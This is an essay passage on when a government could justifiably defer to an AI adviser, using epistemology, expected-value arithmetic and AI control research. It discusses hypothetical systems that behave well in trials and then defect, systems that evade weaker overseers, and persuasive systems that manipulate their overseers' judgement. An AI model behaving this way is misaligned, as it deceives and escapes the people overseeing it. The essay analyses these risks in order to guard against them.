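People often trust strangers without checking them, so demanding more from an AI system may seem unfair. Zagzebski argues that people who trust their own faculties are committed to trusting other people's in the same way, and she describes the right attitude as "Innocent until proven guilty". On her view, another person's belief is always some reason to believe the same thing, though other evidence can easily outweigh that reason.

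This default trust is too weak to justify deference. It rests on other people being basically similar to oneself, and Zagzebski asks for a further judgement before treating anyone as a superior. The hydrologists, who disagree with the system, are entitled to default trust as well. The ministers also know that training may have rewarded the system for winning approval, which counts against trusting it by default. Everyday trust mostly involves small stakes. A tourist who follows a stranger's directions to the station might save ten minutes or lose ten, so the stranger only has to be right more often than not.

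A deeper objection is that all checking relies on faculties that nobody has independently checked, because people can't test their eyesight, memory and reasoning without using some of them. Zagzebski concludes that people can't avoid trusting their own faculties, and that the only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection, now and in the future. If the ministers can trust their own unchecked reasoning, perhaps they can trust an unchecked adviser too.

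But the ministers need their eyes and their reasoning even to follow the adviser, so trusting it would add another unchecked source without removing any. The same argument would let them trust two advisers that contradicted each other. Even if nobody can prove that human faculties are reliable, people can still find mistakes by checking one against another, as when a second engineer reads the tide gauge and gets a different number.

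Zagzebski also allows people to accept an authority if doing so makes them more likely to form beliefs that will survive their own reflection. This test is risky when the adviser is very persuasive. With an ordinary adviser, beliefs that survive reflection are probably more likely to be true. But a system that advised the cabinet for ten years could shape how the ministers reflected, and false beliefs might then survive.

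Another possible objection to demanding verification is that the demand can never be met, because only the wise can recognise wisdom. Zagzebski replies that reflective people can recognise it, even across centuries, and gives Jesus, Socrates and the Buddha as examples. But all three were extremely persuasive or had followers who were, and people who were equally wise but less persuasive may have been forgotten. Her examples therefore can't show that anyone is good at telling wisdom from persuasiveness.

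A better reply is that verification comes in degrees. The argument in the *Charmides* fails wherever people can judge the results without having the skill, and modest evidence may be enough for a low-stakes decision. On some questions, perhaps including how to weigh today's residents against people in 2100, no available evidence may be enough, but being unable to verify an AI's wisdom on those questions doesn't justify deferring to it.

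### How sure the ministers need to be

Keeping the decision in human hands has costs too. If the system really is wiser, people will suffer from every mistake it would have prevented while the ministers were testing it. The ministers can compare these costs with the risks of deferring. Let p be the probability that the system is wiser than they are, including about what is worth pursuing. Let G be what they gain by deferring if it is wiser, and L what they lose if it is merely persuasive, both compared with deciding for themselves. On average, deferring gains

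p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only if p is greater than L / (G + L). If G is 1 and L is 9, as it might be if wrongly abandoning three towns would be nine times as bad as rightly moving them would be good, the ministers should defer only if they are more than 90% sure. At 80% they would lose 1.0 on average, and at 95% they would gain 0.5.

If the ministers start out 20% confident that the system is wiser, then to get above 90% they need evidence more than 36 times as likely to come from a wiser system as from a merely persuasive one. An afternoon of good answers is not nearly enough. Suppose they have a set of independent tests, each of which a wiser system would pass 90% of the time and a merely persuasive one 30% of the time. If the system passed three, their confidence would rise to 87%, and if it passed a fourth, to 95%.

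The same arithmetic shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a better test is available that a wiser system passes 90% of the time and a merely persuasive one 10%. The ministers can defer now, or run the test and defer only if the system passes. The table gives the average gain from each policy, before subtracting any loss from the delay.

| Chance that the system is wiser | Defer now | Test first |
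|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.0 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.88 |

If the ministers are 95% confident that the system is wiser, testing is worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.31. At 99%, they should defer without the test, even if testing involves no loss, because most of the systems it rejected would really be wiser. So people who already have very good evidence can be wrong to keep asking for more.

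In these sums, every bad system is equally harmful. Suppose instead that the ministers think there is a 92% chance that the system is wiser, with a gain of 1, a 7% chance that it is merely persuasive, with a loss of 3, and a 1% chance that it is hostile, with a loss of 500. Deferring would then lose 4.3 on average, almost entirely because of the 1% chance that the system is hostile. A clean record can't easily rule out such a small chance, so the ministers would do better to limit how much damage a hostile system could cause.

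Urgency can lower the threshold for deferring. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the much larger decision of whether people should let AI systems manage the risks from AI itself. It predicts that refusing to defer will become increasingly impractical as AI improves. It strongly favours having more time for safety work, but argues that if people have to rush, the best strategy is probably to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. It warns that if time is running out, deferring might be extremely risky at the "indifference point", its term for the point at which deferring looks better than the alternatives.

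In the ministers' case, if their own plan became so dangerous that G rose from 1 to 9, the threshold would fall from 90% to 50%. They would then need less evidence, but they would have no more of it than before. They should check where they got their estimate of the danger, because a merely persuasive system could lower the threshold by convincing them that there was no time to test it.

### Trials that can be undone

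Being able to undo the move lowers the threshold, but trying the advice on a small scale doesn't by itself. If the ministers moved a tenth of the houses, G might fall to 0.1 and L to 0.9, and they would still need to be 90% sure.

Suppose the government buys forty of the most exposed houses from owners who want to sell, and rents them out for five years before demolishing any. If the advice proves bad, the government can resell them, so L might be only 0.1, which would lower the threshold to 50%. The trial also shows how many people are willing to sell, what it costs and how the families fare, and the system can predict all of these beforehand. If that information is worth 0.05 whatever the result, the ministers should run the trial if they think there is more than a 25% chance that the system is wiser.

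An irreversible handover has neither advantage. If a law gave the system permanent control of the coastal budget and the system were merely persuasive, the ministers would bear the full loss. They might find this out, but too late to act, and by then the system could be writing the reports they relied on. Redwood Research notes that people have a better chance of recovering from a mistaken handover if the system is weaker, but doesn't consider this promising.

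Small trials can mislead if a system behaves differently when more is at stake. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* imagines a system that plans to do its six-month tasks safely and then defect when people give it the job of creating its successor. Every trial before that point would go well. The essay argues that people may be able to detect such a plan in the system's reasoning, and that this problem is easier to solve than making safety carry over to very different tasks. Until people can reliably detect such plans, a good trial is evidence mainly about decisions with similar stakes.

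A trial can also become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. The hydrologists may leave because nobody consults them, or the system may persuade ministers to extend the trial every year. The government could guard against this by setting an end date and a standard for success in advance. It could also pay the hydrologists to keep producing their own plans, and let people who haven't been taking the system's advice decide whether to continue the trial.

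### One kind of question at a time

People defer to calculators on long division, but not on personal decisions such as whether to have children. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses calculators to explain when a technology has legitimate authority. People can rely on it for a task if they understand well enough what it does and what it can't do.

The ministers could likewise defer to the system on surge heights, where it has a tested record, and keep the decision about the towns. Before deferring to it on building costs too, they would need evidence that it is reliable on those. Redwood Research similarly distinguishes deferring task by task from full deference, in which people trust AI systems with everything and would be in trouble if the systems were seeking power for themselves.

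Deferring to an AI on everything requires much more evidence than deferring to it on any one kind of question. If the ministers were 95% sure that the system was better than they were on each of 20 kinds of question, and these were independent, the chance that it was better on all of them would be only 36%. They might still get better results overall by deferring on everything, provided the system's weak subjects weren't the ones where mistakes do the most harm.

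General deference would also cover the question of whether to go on deferring. If the ministers relied on the system to tell them whether a failed forecast should worry them, no failure could change their minds unless the system told them it should. Whatever else they hand over, they need to keep judging for themselves whether to defer, and to keep the staff and measurements they use to make that judgement.

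### Using weaker systems to verify stronger ones

The ministers might verify a system only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to verify a stronger one, and repeat this until they reach a system far beyond them. Redwood Research hopes for something similar. The first systems people deferred to would make their successors better aligned and wiser, and would decide when it was safe to build them. First systems good enough for this to keep working would be in what Redwood Research calls the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but isn't sure how hard it is to reach. With a good start and a short lead over other dangers, it tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%.

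The ministers can't use that estimate to recognise a good start. Redwood Research mostly assumes that people have separately ensured that the first systems aren't scheming and that behavioural tests aren't badly misleading. Ensuring both is among the main difficulties for a cabinet with an unverified adviser.

Errors also accumulate along the chain, because one bad system that passes can approve others. If each link has a 95% chance of being sound and the links are independent, a chain of five has a 77% chance of being sound throughout, and a chain of ten has a 60% chance. For a chain of ten to be 90% reliable, each link would need to be about 99% reliable.

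Shorter steps make each link safer but add more links. Engels and colleagues model this by treating each link as a contest between a trusted overseer and a stronger system trying to evade it. As an illustration, suppose the final system is 800 Elo points ahead of the first overseer. Suppose too that catching misbehaviour is easier than hiding it, so that an overseer beats an equally capable system 10 times out of 11. Their formula gives these results:

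| Number of links | Chance that each link succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four links works best here, but it still fails two times out of three. If overseers had no advantage over equally capable systems, breaking the gap into steps would lower the chance of success, from 1% with one link to 0.3% with four.

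Engels and colleagues also estimated low success rates for three of the games they studied with real language models. At a gap of 400 points, even with the best number of links, overseers would succeed 13.5% of the time at finding the secret killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0% at catching flaws hidden in computer programs, and 9.4% in a war game about an AI trying to escape from its developer. These games are much simpler than real oversight, so the figures are better evidence that errors multiply than of how fast they multiply.

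The links probably aren't independent either, because systems that share a mistake would approve it in one another. The ministers could reduce this problem by testing each new system against outcomes, such as surge heights, rather than relying only on its predecessor's approval. If these tests caught four out of five bad links, a 95% reliable link would become 99% reliable, and the chain of ten would be sound about 90% of the time.

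Several different checks at each link would also help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a protocol in which a user accepts a model's answer only if it passes checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. Three independent checks that each let through at most 10% of false claims would together let through at most 0.1%.

Tests against outcomes can't correct a mistake about values in the same way. If the first system gives people in 2100 too little weight and the ministers don't notice, it may approve a successor that does the same.

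### Wisdom and the right to rule

If the ministers verified that the system was wiser than they were about the towns, they would have a reason to believe its advice, but nobody would yet have a duty to obey it. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren accepts that an authority's word can replace a person's own reasons for a belief, but argues that Zagzebski overlooks important differences between authority over beliefs and political authority. Redwood Research would likewise keep humans in control of long-term decisions about values, such as how people should govern the Earth.

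A surgeon who knows which operation a patient needs still has to ask for her consent. The residents of the three towns can question the ministers who want to move them, and can take those ministers to court and vote them out. The residents would be just as entitled to do this if the system's advice were right.
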